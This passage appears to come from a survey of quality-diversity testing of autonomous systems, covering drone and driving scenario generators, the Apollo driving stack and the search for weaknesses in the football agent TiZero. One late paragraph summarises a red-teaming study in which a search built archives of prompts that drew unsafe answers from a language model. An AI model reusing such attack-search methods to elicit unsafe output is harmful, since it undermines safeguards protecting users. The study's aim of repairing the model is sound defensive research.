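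*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes a simpler method, which won the drone competitions in 2025. The tool generates tests almost at random and tries them in a simplified simulator that is about ten times as fast as the full one. It then reruns only the tests that look dangerous, using the full simulator. Like a surrogate model, this reduces the number of full simulations, but it doesn't need a trained network or an archive.

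The car competitions no longer compare road generators. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in selecting tests from an existing collection, and *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) describes one in ordering existing tests to reveal failures early. The organisers' slides, *SBFT/ICST Tool Competition*, list 32,580 roads from three generators as the benchmark. Drone teams still have to generate obstacles under the 2026 rules of ICST, a software-testing conference. The 2024 drone contest remains the clearest independent test of illumination search against rivals on equal budgets, and the illumination-search tool was neither the best nor the worst.

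### Training on the failing roads

The follow-up study showed where training data were missing but did not include retraining the network. The same researchers did that later, with tools that generate many failures for one cell of the map. An engineer might choose a cell with sharp bends because a car has encountered such roads in use and the training set contains hardly any.

*DeepAtash* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) first did this for networks that classify images and text. The tool searches for inputs that lie in or near the chosen cell, make the network fail, and differ from those already found. Fine-tuning, or further training, on these inputs improved the networks' performance on the chosen kind of input and, to the researchers' surprise, on ordinary inputs.

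For driving, this search spent too many simulations on roads that fell in the wrong cell or caused no failure. In *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), the same three researchers introduced DeepAtash-LR, which adds a surrogate model to predict the driving measures and the chance of a failure. It simulates a road only if the road is likely to fall in the chosen cell and make the car fail. DeepAtash-LR found up to 60 times as many suitable failures as the baseline. After fine-tuning on them, the lane-keeping network did much better in cells where it had previously failed every time, without getting significantly worse elsewhere.

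The researchers have shown that failures from chosen cells can help repair a lane-keeping network, at least in one simulator. The map may not have been necessary, because extra training on any varied set of failing roads might also help. To measure what the map contributes, one could fine-tune a second copy of the network on the same number of failing roads chosen without the map, then test both copies on new roads.

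People still have to choose the measures for these maps. Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella automated this step for image classifiers in *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search* (2026). Their tool, DeepTheia, takes the measures from the inner layers of a neural network and condenses them into a few axes. The axes have no names, but independent assessors found the groups of failures understandable in over 78 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from zero to as much as 99.96 per cent on combinations the classifier had always got wrong. With unnamed axes for roads, an engineer would still need to work out what the examples in a cell have in common before requesting more of them as training data, whereas they could request "sharp bends" directly.

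## Dangerous traffic built from recorded driving

The roads in the lane-keeping tests had no other traffic. *CaDRE* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) puts the tested car among other vehicles and searches for ways one of them could endanger it. It starts from recordings of real traffic so that the scenes stay close to real driving. Other groups have made up all the traffic around a complete driving system and looked for different failures without an archive. Both approaches have to deal with crashes that are not the tested car's fault.

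### One recorded vehicle, driven differently

The recordings come from nuPlan, a public dataset of real driving. Huang and colleagues picked three 15-second scenes: an unprotected turn across traffic, a high-speed lane change, and a U-turn. In each scene, they chose the five vehicles that were closest to the tested car on average. They ran a separate search for each vehicle, changing only that vehicle's driving.

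Moving the vehicle's recorded positions directly could make it jump sideways. The program instead works out which steering and acceleration would have produced the recorded path, adds a change to both at every time step, and computes the new path from the same starting point. It uses the *bicycle model*, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. If v is the speed, δ the steering angle and L the distance between the axles, the car turns at a rate of

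v · tan(δ) / L.

If a car with a wheelbase of 3 metres is driving straight at 10 metres a second, one extra degree of steering held for two seconds puts it about 1.2 metres to the side of its recorded path. Small steering changes can therefore turn a close pass into a crash.

A scenario is the whole list of changes, one to acceleration and one to steering at each time step. At ten steps a second, a 15-second scene would need 300 numbers, compared with nine in the joystick study. Acceleration can change by at most 2 metres per second squared, and steering by at most 22.5 degrees.

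Huang and colleagues rely on these limits for realism, but the steering limit is loose. At 10 metres a second, a car steering at the full 22.5 degrees would follow a circle with a radius of about 7 metres. This requires a sideways acceleration of nearly 14 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can hold, but the bicycle model allows it because it has no limit on grip. The simulator also ignores lanes and barriers, so a vehicle may drive through a barrier on its way to a crash. A scene therefore starts realistically, because it comes from a recording, but may not stay realistic. Huang and colleagues suggest removing scenarios in which the vehicle leaves the drivable area.

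### Two crashes from the same turn

The objective depends on what the changed vehicle hits:

- 1 if it hits the tested car,
- 0 if it hits any other vehicle,
- exp(−d) if it hits nothing, where d is its smallest distance from the tested car in metres.

Passing at 1 metre scores 0.37 and passing at 3 metres scores 0.05, so the search can progress from near misses to crashes.

The archive has 4,000 cells (10 × 20 × 20), defined by three measures. The first is the average size of the steering changes up to the impact, divided into 10 intervals. The second is the time of the impact as a share of the scene's length, and the third is the direction of the impact as seen from the tested car, each divided into 20 intervals. If there is no crash, the moment of closest approach counts as the impact.

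Huang and colleagues describe two crashes that the search generated from the recorded turn across traffic. In one, the other vehicle steers slightly off its recorded path and hits the right side of the tested car. In the other, it overtakes on the left and hits the left side. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the archive would treat the two crashes. An angle of 0 degrees is straight ahead, and positive angles are to the left.

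| | Recorded drive | Slight change of path | Overtaking on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Passes at 3 metres | Hits the right side | Hits the left side |
| Objective | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Average steering change | 0° | 2° | 8° |
| Time of impact | 6.3 s (0.42) | 6.3 s (0.42) | 9.3 s (0.62) |
| Direction of impact | −80° | −80° | 80° |

Both crashes score 1, but they belong to different cells, so the search keeps both. A tester who wants to know how the car handles a late impact from the left can look up the cell for that kind of crash.

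### Restarting next to empty cells

CaDRE uses CMA-ME and changes only how the search restarts. In each round, the program simulates 36 lists of steering and acceleration changes. If none of them is added to the archive, the search restarts from an elite.

This is likely to happen often. Every crash scores exactly 1, so no new crash can improve a cell that already holds one. CMA-ME picks the elite for a restart at random, and may pick one whose neighbouring cells are already full. CaDRE favours elites with empty neighbours. If rᵢ is the share of empty cells around elite i, the program picks that elite with probability

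pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ),

where the *temperature* τ sets how strong the preference is. Suppose there are three elites, with 90, 50 and 10 per cent of their neighbouring cells empty. At τ = 1 the program picks them with probabilities of 47, 32 and 21 per cent. At τ = 0.2 it picks the one with the most empty neighbours 87 per cent of the time. At a very high temperature all three are equally likely, as in CMA-ME.

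Huang and colleagues tried the rule at two temperatures in the lane-change scene. The table gives the QD-score for each of the five vehicles.

| Vehicle | Random restarts | Temperature A | Temperature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,808 | 1,855 | 2,026 |
| 2 | 519 | 639 | 691 |
| 3 | 1,277 | 1,133 | 1,229 |
| 4 | 1,393 | 1,515 | 1,367 |
| 5 | 1,444 | 1,299 | 1,563 |
| Total | 6,441 | 6,441 | 6,876 |

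Huang and colleagues emphasise the 33 per cent gain for vehicle 2, which was the hardest to make dangerous, but each temperature lowered the score for two of the five vehicles. Over all five, temperature A made no difference and temperature B added 6.8 per cent, which is weak evidence that the rule helps. One possible reason for the mixed results is that some empty cells are impossible to fill. In the turn across traffic, for example, no vehicle starts near the front of the tested car, so an early frontal crash is almost impossible. The rule still gives priority to elites next to such cells, and the search can waste restarts there. Huang and colleagues did not try CMA-MAE, which works better on flat objectives.

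### A larger archive, but a simple driver

The researchers compared CaDRE with random search, CMA-ES and three methods based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. GOOSE learns to bend the other vehicle's path, REINFORCE trains many candidates at once, and SVPG also makes the candidates differ from one another. All methods simulated the same number of scenarios. The table shows coverage, with the QD-score in brackets, averaged over the five vehicles.

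| Method | Turn across traffic | Lane change | U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.0% (285) | 16.2% (209) | 18.8% (320) |
| GOOSE | 27.9% (429) | 25.7% (443) | 14.1% (325) |
| CMA-ES | 18.2% (489) | 16.3% (347) | 22.8% (502) |
| REINFORCE | 21.0% (551) | 24.3% (472) | 28.6% (731) |
| SVPG | 21.9% (553) | 26.5% (437) | 29.0% (665) |
| CaDRE | 56.5% (1,884) | 54.1% (1,375) | 54.2% (1,699) |

CaDRE covered about twice as much of the archive as the best other method in each scene, and its QD-score was 2.3 to 3.4 times as high. Most of this lead comes from CMA-ME itself. With random restarts, the search already averaged a QD-score of 1,288 in the lane-change scene, where the best other method reached 472. None of the other methods used the three measures to guide its search, so the comparison mainly confirms that using them helps fill the archive. MAP-Elites, which also uses such measures,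 would have been a harder test.

The driver under test is a short set of rules. It follows the recorded path until another vehicle comes within 5 metres and within 45 degrees of straight ahead, then brakes at 7 metres per second squared and steers away. Braking at that rate stops a car within 5 metres only if it is travelling at less than about 30 kilometres an hour. The driver also ignores vehicles beside or behind it, where three quarters of the archive's impact directions lie.

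The archives therefore show how many kinds of crash the search can create for a very simple driver, but little about the weaknesses of real driving software, which would normally react much earlier. CaDRE needs only the result of each simulation, so it could test any driver, but a complete driving system would make every simulation slower.

### Changing every road user at once

In *SCENORITA*, Huai, Almanee and colleagues (2023) tested Apollo, open-source driving software that the Chinese company Baidu developed and has used in a robotaxi service. Their tool, scenoRITA, creates traffic without starting from recordings. It places 10 to 30 cars, cyclists and pedestrians anywhere on a detailed map of real streets and sends the tested car on a different route in each scenario.

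In earlier tools, such as AV-Fuzzer, the search could change only a few properties of the other road users, and a person had to set up each type of scene by hand. In scenoRITA, the search can change every road user's type, size, speed, starting point and destination. It can also create new road users by swapping properties between two existing ones. If a pedestrian inherits a car's speed of 50 kilometres an hour, the program replaces it with a random speed that a pedestrian can reach. Apollo's own route-finding methods provide valid paths for the road users.

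The search has five objectives, which are to bring other road users close to the tested car and to make the car speed, straddle two lanes for too long, accelerate sharply or brake hard. The evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II keeps scenarios that do well on different objectives and favours those that differ from the rest. This encourages variety, but the algorithm doesn't reserve places for scenarios based on where or how the failure happens.

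On the San Francisco map, the scenarios took Apollo through all 91 junctions and past 177 of the 201 traffic signals. AV-Fuzzer, which Huai and colleagues ran on the same map, stayed on one straight lane. The wider coverage also exposed a map error that made the car stop and never start again. Apollo's developers accepted the researchers' correction.

### What counts as a different failure

scenoRITA recorded 5,617 violations over five 12-hour runs on each of four maps. Many were near copies, so the program grouped violations with similar features into clusters. For a collision, the features are the place, the direction of impact, the tested car's speed, and the type, size and speed of the other road user. Huai and colleagues counted each cluster as one unique violation, and three of the researchers checked the clusters from a third of the runs by hand.

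| Violation | Unique cases |
|---|---|
| Unsafe lane change | 565 |
| Hard braking | 240 |
| Speeding | 208 |
| Sharp acceleration | 71 |
| Collision | 62 |
| Total | 1,146 |

The total of 1,146 overstates the number of different problems in Apollo. The program clustered each run separately and the researchers added the results, so a violation that appeared in all five runs on a map counts five times. Adding only the best run on each map gives 317, so the number of different violations is between 317 and 1,146. Location is also one of the features used for clustering, so the same software fault can count again at every junction where it appears.

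On the San Francisco map, scenoRITA found 431 unique violations in the time AV-Fuzzer took to find 7. The comparison with another tool, AutoFuzz, is less fair because AutoFuzz could run for only about an hour at a time. AutoFuzz found 37 unique violations on the same map and scenoRITA found 305, or roughly seven per hour for AutoFuzz and five for scenoRITA. Searches tend to find new failures fastest at the beginning, so these rates don't show that AutoFuzz is better, but they undermine the claim that scenoRITA was seven times more effective.

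Later studies group failures more coarsely. *Dynasto* (2026) reports about 200 unique failures for each driving system it tests, which clustering reduces to about 12 patterns per system, few enough for a developer to look through in an afternoon. The patterns include changing lanes into a neighbouring car and failing to brake when the car in front slows down. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) counts types of collision and reports up to 12 types in a single run on Apollo, twice as many as rival tools found. Its method first looks for conflicts, which are much more common than collisions, and then tries to turn them into collisions. AV-Fuzzer, by contrast, kept returning to the same near-collision, which raised its number of crashes without adding new kinds.

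A count of 12 patterns, 62 collisions or 2,200 filled cells depends on how finely the researchers divided the failures, so these numbers can't rank the methods. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that studies have also measured diversity by collision angles, by the final positions of the vehicles and by how much of a neural network a scenario activates. Yang, Zhou and Chen compared several search tools for driving systems and found that the choice of starting scenarios can bias the results. They recommend reporting how much of the map a tool covers alongside the unique violations it finds. *Drivora* (2026) offers a common platform because studies use different simulators, driving systems and ranges of scenarios.

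Simulated driving can also vary from run to run, so repeating a test doesn't always reproduce the crash. This especially affects an archive, because a scenario that leads to a crash by chance in one run scores 1 and keeps its cell for the rest of the search. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned 658 collision failures into repeatable tests of the planning software alone.

### Diversity without an archive

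*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025), a quality-diversity study of terrain for walking robots, still cites CaDRE as the example from driving. Several tools for complete driving systems have the same aim but use other methods. *BehAVExplor* (2023) describes a search on Apollo that keeps a scenario if it makes the tested car behave in a new way. The program learns how to group behaviours, so developers don't have to choose measures, but they can't ask in advance for a particular kind of failure, as they can with CaDRE.

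*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents EVITA, a search method for testing several self-driving cars that share the road. EVITA rewards frequent interactions between the cars, interactions unlike those in earlier scenarios, and a small number of cars. Because diversity is one of these three objectives, the search can keep an unusual scenario even if no car comes close to crashing.

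*On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) learns from recorded traffic and produces scenarios at a chosen level of risk. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) uses nuPlan, like CaDRE, but trains a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into plausible traffic step by step. The model can make a chosen vehicle brake suddenly or cut in while the other vehicles keep moving in a coordinated way. This addresses a weakness of CaDRE, which changes one vehicle at a time. But sampling varied scenes from a model doesn't guarantee a dangerous scene for each combination of conditions, which an archive is meant to provide.

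There is little sign of these methods in official use. Two of CaDRE's authors worked at a research centre of Bosch, a major car-parts supplier, but the paper does not report that Bosch used the method in its own testing. Neither CaDRE nor scenoRITA reports use by a regulator. *A Taxonomy and Comprehensive Survey of Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes regulatory acceptance as a future goal and suggests that shared, standardised collections of scenarios could help.

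### Crashes that no driver could avoid

In one 12-hour run, AV-Fuzzer produced 190 collisions with Apollo. In 69 of them another vehicle rear-ended Apollo, and in the other 121 another vehicle changed lanes recklessly. In the scenoRITA study, Huai and colleagues count none of the 190 as a failure of Apollo. If they are right, these collisions give Apollo's developers nothing to fix.

Their tool filters out such cases by ignoring any collision in which the other road user hits the tested car from behind or is on a lane boundary at the time. This rule is easy to apply, but it sorts crashes by who is to blame, not by whether the tested car could have avoided them. Suppose another car cuts in 15 metres ahead, driving 5 metres per second slower than the tested car. The tested car can avoid a crash by braking gently, at about 0.8 metres per second squared. If it doesn't brake and hits the other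 car while that car is still crossing the line, the tool ignores the crash, although a careful driver would have avoided it easily.

scenoRITA's rule for crashes from behind has a similar gap. *Dynasto* describes a pattern in which the tested car merges too closely in front of another vehicle, which then hits it from behind. The rule would discard this crash even though the tested car causes it.

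Among the collisions that scenoRITA kept, one was clearly Apollo's fault. A slow vehicle was travelling straight ahead at 3.3 metres a second, but Apollo predicted that it would leave the road to the left. Apollo therefore kept driving at 8.3 metres a second when it was only 7 metres away, and hit it from behind. Huai and colleagues calculate that Apollo needed to brake at 4.92 metres per second squared. That is the braking needed to stop completely within 7 metres. The other vehicle was still moving, so slowing to its speed would have taken only about

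(8.33 − 3.3)² / (2 × 7.07) ≈ 1.8 metres per second squared.

The crash was even easier to avoid than the researchers say.

Assigning blame is also a problem for violations that aren't crashes. scenoRITA reports any braking harder than 4 metres per second squared as a violation, even when a car brakes at 5 to avoid a reckless driver and is right to do so. Huai and colleagues describe all 1,146 violations as evidence of bugs, but collisions are the only type for which they checked every case by hand.

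Some collisions result from errors in the simulator. When Huai and colleagues ran AutoFuzz with the simulator's exact data on the surroundings, that data omitted the pedestrians, so Apollo drove into them.

CaDRE has no filter for unavoidable collisions. A vehicle that swerves into the tested car from the side scores 1, the same as one that the car should have seen and avoided. CaDRE limits the other vehicle's steering and acceleration, but this doesn't ensure that the tested car has time to react.

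A higher collision rate can mean that crashes have become harder to avoid. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues use a language model to generate a threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck. They then move the surrounding traffic to block the car's view and its escape routes. The tested cars crashed in 82.0 per cent of scenarios, compared with 75.1 per cent for the best earlier method. Less room to escape makes good drivers crash more often too, so the higher rate doesn't show that the method finds more faults. Tests with real vehicles and a survey of drivers support the claim that the scenarios are plausible, but a plausible crash can still be unavoidable.

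A better filter is to check whether driving differently would have prevented the crash. Huai and colleagues mention a search by Calò and colleagues that looks only for collisions the car could have avoided by taking another path. *Differential testing* runs several driving systems in the same situation and compares what they do. *A Differential Testing Framework to Identify Critical AV Failures* proposes this because there is seldom a single correct way to drive, which makes it hard to define mistakes in advance. If three systems stop in time and the fourth crashes, the fourth probably has a fault. If all four crash, the crash may be unavoidable, or the systems may share a weakness.

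The same check would take little computation for CaDRE, because its simulator is fast and each archive holds only about 2,200 elites. Replaying them with a driver that starts braking at 20 metres instead of 5 would show which crashes depend on the late reaction. The replacement driver must not know what is about to happen, though. A driver that knows a car will swerve in two seconds can avoid almost any crash, so its success wouldn't show that the tested car made a mistake.

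## A football-playing agent that scores own goals

After a crash, a tester can put a different driver in the same situation to find out whether the crash could have been avoided. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, built this kind of comparison into the search. Their method, MADRID, looks for positions in a simulated football match from which a very strong team does worse than a weaker team would. It found many, including some from which the strong team shot the ball into its own goal.

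### A team that practised against itself

Google Research modelled its football simulator on popular video games. A full match has eleven players on each side and lasts five minutes, or 3,000 time steps. The usual rules on offside, penalties and cards apply. At each step, a player takes one of 19 actions, such as running in one of eight directions, sprinting, passing or shooting. Outcomes are partly random, so the same shot from the same spot can go in or miss.

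*TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent of the same name, trained to control all ten outfield players while the goalkeeper follows fixed rules. The ten players share one neural network, but each decides separately. The network's input is a list of 268 numbers that describe the ball, the other players and the state of the match, and mark who is offside.

A team of beginners hardly ever scores, so training started with slow opponents and with the ball and players close to the opponents' goal. The difficulty rose in ten stages. TiZero then played against a growing pool of its own earlier versions. In one phase of this training, the chance of meeting a particular version was proportional to (1 − p)², where p is TiZero's probability of beating it. A version that TiZero beat half the time therefore came up 25 times as often as one it beat 90 per cent of the time.

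Training took 45 days on 800 processors and two graphics cards. Against a pool of other agents, TiZero won 85 per cent of its matches, while the next best agent, TiKick, won 54 per cent. TiZero also led a public ranking in October 2022. At the same conference, Xu, Liang and colleagues presented another strong agent in *Fictitious Cross-Play* (2023). It won over 94 per cent of its matches against TiKick and the simulator's hardest built-in bot, but those results don't show whether it was better than TiZero. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2025) still describes TiZero as state of the art and builds on it.

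### Regret

A search for goals against TiZero would mostly find hopeless positions, such as an opponent with the ball in front of an open goal. Samvelyan and colleagues wanted positions from which another team would have done better, so they used *regret* as the objective. Let V(A, B) be the average result for team A when it plays a scenario against team B. TiZero's regret in that scenario is

V(best, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero),

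where "best" is the policy that would do best against TiZero from this position. The opponent is TiZero in both terms, so the only difference is who plays for the first team. If nobody could avoid conceding a goal, the two terms are equal and the regret is 0.

Nobody knows the best policy, so the researchers replaced it with a *reference policy*, another football agent that they could run:

V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

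This estimate can't be larger than the true regret, because no reference policy does better than the best one. Suppose the best policy would average 0.8 in some scenario, a reference policy averages 0.5, and TiZero averages 0.1. The true regret is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.4. A reference policy can be useful even if it is much weaker than TiZero over a whole match, as long as it does better from this one position. A negative estimate means that this reference policy gives no useful information about the true regret, which is never below 0.

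Each rollout ends with the first goal or after 128 steps, about 13 seconds of play. The result is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if neither team scores.

| First team played by the reference policy | First team played by TiZero | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (1) | Scores (1) | 0 |
| Scores (1) | No goal (0) | 1 |
| No goal (0) | Concedes (−1) | 1 |
| Scores (1) | Concedes (−1) | 2 |
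| Concedes (−1) | Concedes (−1) | 0 |

A regret of 1 can therefore mean that TiZero missed a chance the reference policy took, or that TiZero let in a goal the reference policy prevented. The highest possible regret is 2.

Because chance affects the outcome, the researchers repeated each comparison four times and averaged the results. One scenario had an estimated regret of 1.75, which is only possible if three results were 2 and one was 1. So in three of the four repetitions, the reference policy scored and TiZero conceded from the same position.

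Four repetitions are still few for a search that keeps the highest estimate in each cell. Suppose the two policies are equally good in a scenario where either side is equally likely to score first. The true regret is 0, but the average of four repetitions will be 1 or more about one time in seven. A search that tries many such scenarios will keep some whose estimates are too high by chance, and those estimates are no longer lower bounds.

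### An archive of ball positions and rivals

A scenario consists of 42 numbers, the coordinates of the 20 outfield players and the ball. The archive's first two dimensions are the ball's starting position, divided into 160 areas of the pitch. The third is the reference policy used in the comparison. There were 51 reference policies: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and the simulator's easy, medium and hard bots. The archive therefore has 160 × 51 = 8,160 cells.

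An engineer can look up a part of the pitch and see which rivals do better than TiZero from there. Many rivals are useful because each may be good in different situations. The search used CMA-ME, starting from random positions and then shifting the players and the ball. A run of 5,000 rounds took about eight and a half days on one graphics card and ten processor cores.

Random sampling easily fills this archive, unlike in the earlier studies. The ball's starting position alone determines a scenario's area, so random scenarios spread evenly over the pitch. But finding a scenario with high regret in each area is hard.

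The researchers compared MADRID with two simpler searches. One placed the players and the ball at random and kept no archive. Its average regret was slightly below 0, so TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies when play started from random positions. The other also drew every scenario at random but kept the best one for each cell. It did about as well as MADRID at first but then fell behind, because it never built on the scenarios it had found.

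In about 90 per cent of the scenarios MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70 per cent of the time, and most of the remaining rollouts ended without a goal.

The 90 per cent is a share of the archive, not of TiZero's matches, and luck probably accounts for some of it. The second baseline also kept the luckiest results and still did worse, which suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation. Samvelyan and colleagues could have measured luck's effect by adding the finished TiZero as a 52nd reference policy. The true difference between TiZero and itself is 0 in every scenario, so any regret the search found against that copy would be due to chance. Replaying each elite a hundred times would also show which failures are reliable.

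Later versions of TiZero exposed more severe weaknesses than earlier ones, and the three bots were about as good at exposing them as versions from the middle of training. Regret tended to be highest when the ball started near the goal the reference policy was attacking. The time limit may partly explain this, since a team that starts at the other end of the pitch has only 13 seconds to reach the goal and score.

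### What went wrong on the pitch

The researchers watched the highest-scoring scenarios and described 11 kinds of mistake. The archive has no measure for these mistakes, and the researchers didn't report how often each occurred.

A mistake could mean that TiZero lacks a skill, doesn't follow a rule of the game, or has learned to pursue something other than winning. Regret can't distinguish between these explanations because it depends only on who scores. The way Lin and colleagues trained TiZero and the way it normally plays give some clues.

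**Passes to offside players.** TiZero often passed to a teammate who was clearly offside. A player in the opponents' half is offside when they are ahead of the ball and past all the opponents but one, usually the goalkeeper. Passing to that player gives the other team a free kick. From the same positions, the reference policies kept the ball, ran at the goal and scored. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that TiZero lacks a deep understanding of the rules.

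But Lin and colleagues show TiZero using the offside rule to its advantage. In one match its defenders line up high on the pitch, so that an opponent who receives a forward pass is offside. In another, a forward times a run to stay onside. TiZero's input also marks offside players, so it doesn't have to work this out from their positions. TiZero seems to have learned to respond to the rule in familiar situations, but not in all the positions in the archive. A simple test would be to move the last defender back in one of these scenarios until the teammate is onside. If TiZero passes equally often in both versions, it is ignoring the rule there.

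**Unforced own goals.** In some scenarios, TiZero's players shot the ball into their own goal for no visible reason. The reference policies counterattacked from the same positions. TiZero clearly hasn't learned to aim for own goals in general, since it averaged 3.42 goals per match in normal play and its training penalized conceding a goal as much as it rewarded scoring one.

TiZero could still have learned a slightly different aim, such as shooting at whichever goal is nearer. Early in training the ball started close to the opponents' goal, so this aim would have worked just as well as the right one. But in full matches it would have led to own goals whenever TiZero won the ball in front of its own goal, so training should have removed it. A mistake in an unfamiliar position is therefore more likely, though the published examples aren't enough to be sure. To test this, one could move the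 ball along the pitch in small steps and record where TiZero shoots. A switch to its own goal as soon as that goal is nearer would suggest a wrong aim, while own goals from a few scattered positions would suggest mistakes.

In one scenario, an opponent walks the ball past three of TiZero's defenders and scores. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, TiZero's players sprint all the time, and its defenders mostly try to block an opponent instead of tackling. The defenders seem not to have learned how to stop a slow player. A team that trains against copies of itself gets little practice at this if the copies all sprint too.

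This explanation is less convincing if the slow runner was an earlier version of TiZero, since TiZero may have played against that version in training. The study doesn't identify the slow runner's policy. If it was one of the bots, its style was probably new to TiZero.

The scenario also shows that high regret can indicate a weakness in the opposing team. The three defenders belong to TiZero, which is playing against the reference policy. Regret is high because a slower player can exploit the gap in TiZero's defence, but TiZero sprints as usual when it takes the reference policy's place and doesn't exploit the gap.

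TiZero often shot from the side, where the goalkeeper could easily block the ball, while the reference policies moved towards the centre first. TiZero also shot while sprinting, whereas the reference policies scored more often because they slowed down before shooting. Both weaknesses look like missing skills, since TiZero was attempting to score but doing it badly.

With the bots as reference policies, TiZero's most common problem was instead waiting too long to shoot and losing the ball to the goalkeeper or a defender. Some of the regret for waiting may come from the 128-step limit. In a full match, a team that keeps the ball for 13 seconds and scores later has made no mistake, but here the result counts as 0. Longer scenarios would show how much the limit matters.

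**Not passing to better-placed teammates.** TiZero sometimes ran at the goal and shot when a teammate had a better chance, whereas all three bots regularly made the pass. TiZero misjudges particular positions, but there is no sign that it avoids passing in general. Lin and colleagues counted 19.2 passes per match for TiZero and 11.5 for the hard bot, and TiZero set up over six times as many goals with a pass. They also rewarded successful passes in training.

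Of the other mistakes, the one most likely to reflect a different aim is that a player with the ball sprints back and forth without getting anywhere. Lin and colleagues gave TiZero a small reward of 0.0001 for every step in which its team had the ball, so this player was collecting some reward. But 128 steps are worth only about 0.013, compared with 1 for a goal, so even a 5 per cent chance of scoring would be worth more. The reward therefore gives TiZero little reason to behave like this, although a network can also learn habits that don't increase its reward. One could test the idea by training a second agent without the possession reward and checking whether its players still run back and forth.

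In other scenarios, the whole team except one attacker ran back to defend while the ball was near the opponents' goal. An attacker also turned away from a loose ball that it could have reached before the goalkeeper. These examples show bad decisions but not their causes.

### Positions that a match might never reach

MADRID can put any outfield player almost anywhere on the pitch, so a scenario can start with defenders scattered as they never would be in a real match. TiZero also trained from varied starting positions, since Lin and colleagues used the ten stages and let the players move at random for a while before some practice games. But these positions came from orderly line-ups, so they differed from a random scatter.

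One reply to this objection is that TiZero coped with random positions slightly better than the reference policies did, so strange positions alone don't put it at a disadvantage. Earlier versions of TiZero had the same kind of training, so the archive's positions should have been just as strange to them.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because the search selects the positions. A high regret in a very unusual position may only mean that both policies behave erratically there and the reference policy happened to do the right thing. Similarly, if two students guess the answers to an exam on a subject neither has studied, an examiner who looks through enough questions will find many that the weaker student got right and the stronger one got wrong. These questions show that the stronger student doesn't know the subject, but not that the weaker student knows it better or that the stronger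 one has any particular misconception.

The objection is stronger for some of the 11 mistakes than for others. Constant sprinting, blocking instead of tackling, and shooting from narrow angles would be visible in ordinary matches, where one could count them. An own goal from a scattered position may never occur in a match. A mistake is also more likely to matter if it still happens after every player has moved a metre or two, because a match is more likely to reach one of many similar bad positions than a single isolated one.

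Starting the search from positions recorded in TiZero's own matches would make the scenarios more realistic, much as the search in recorded traffic started from real drives. The search could also limit how far each player may move from the recorded position. This would probably lower the regret, but TiZero could plausibly run into the failures that remained.

Evidence that an agent has a weakness is stronger when an opponent can expose it through its own play. Samvelyan and colleagues mention a study in which researchers trained a new program to play against KataGo, a leading Go program. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo by tricking it into serious blunders, although amateurs could easily beat the new program. It had to reach the positions where KataGo blundered through its own moves, whereas MADRID's reference policies start in positions where TiZero does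 badly. The archive therefore shows that TiZero can make mistakes, but not that an opponent could cause them.

### Has anyone trained on the failures?

Samvelyan and colleagues left fine-tuning TiZero on the discovered scenarios to future work. The football chapter of Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), repeats the study without retraining TiZero, and no later study appears to have retrained it on the scenarios either. Other researchers could try, because TiZero's final model is available through PyPI, a public index of software packages.

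Two other chapters of the thesis give some idea of what to expect. One describes MAESTRO, a training method for two-player games. It keeps earlier versions of the learner as opponents and, for each one, the environments in which the learner's estimated regret was highest. The learner then trains on these pairs, because an environment may be difficult only against a certain opponent.

Samvelyan tested MAESTRO in a maze game where players tag each other with lasers and in a car-racing game. The trained agents outperformed those from several other methods on mazes and racetracks that none of them had trained on. They also beat specialists trained only on the test maze or track. Training on high-regret scenarios can therefore make an agent better in general. But MAESTRO selected these scenarios throughout training, whereas retraining TiZero would mean repairing a finished agent. Football also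 requires ten players on each team to work together.

In the other chapter, Samvelyan did repair a finished system, a language model. A quality-diversity search produced 15 archives of prompts that led the model to give unsafe answers. Samvelyan fine-tuned the model on 12 of the archives and tested it on the other three. The share of prompts that drew unsafe answers fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent, and scores on two tests of general ability hardly changed. But when the search ran again on the repaired model, 39 per cent of the prompts in the new archive drew unsafe answers.

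The difference between 0.3 and 39 per cent matters for any attempt to repair TiZero. A retrained TiZero might do well in the old scenarios and still have weaknesses that a new search would find. It would also have to play full matches from kick-off, because training from scattered positions could make it worse at ordinary football.

*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) points out that methods like MADRID search for harder scenarios while the tested agent stays the same. Its method, GAME, searches on both sides of the contest. For football, this would mean improving the team and the scenarios in turn, so each new version of the team faces a new search for its weaknesses.

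## Robots that follow written instructions

TiZero practised a single game with a fixed goal. A robot that follows written instructions gets a new goal with each instruction and has to find the right object with its cameras. In 2026, researchers published two quality-diversity searches for such robots. Q-DIG changes only the wording of the instruction, and Q-DEG changes only the arrangement of the scene. In Q-DEG's tests on a real arm, the gripper of the less robust models often ended up at the same wrong spot. These models may have learned where an object usually stands instead of how to find it.

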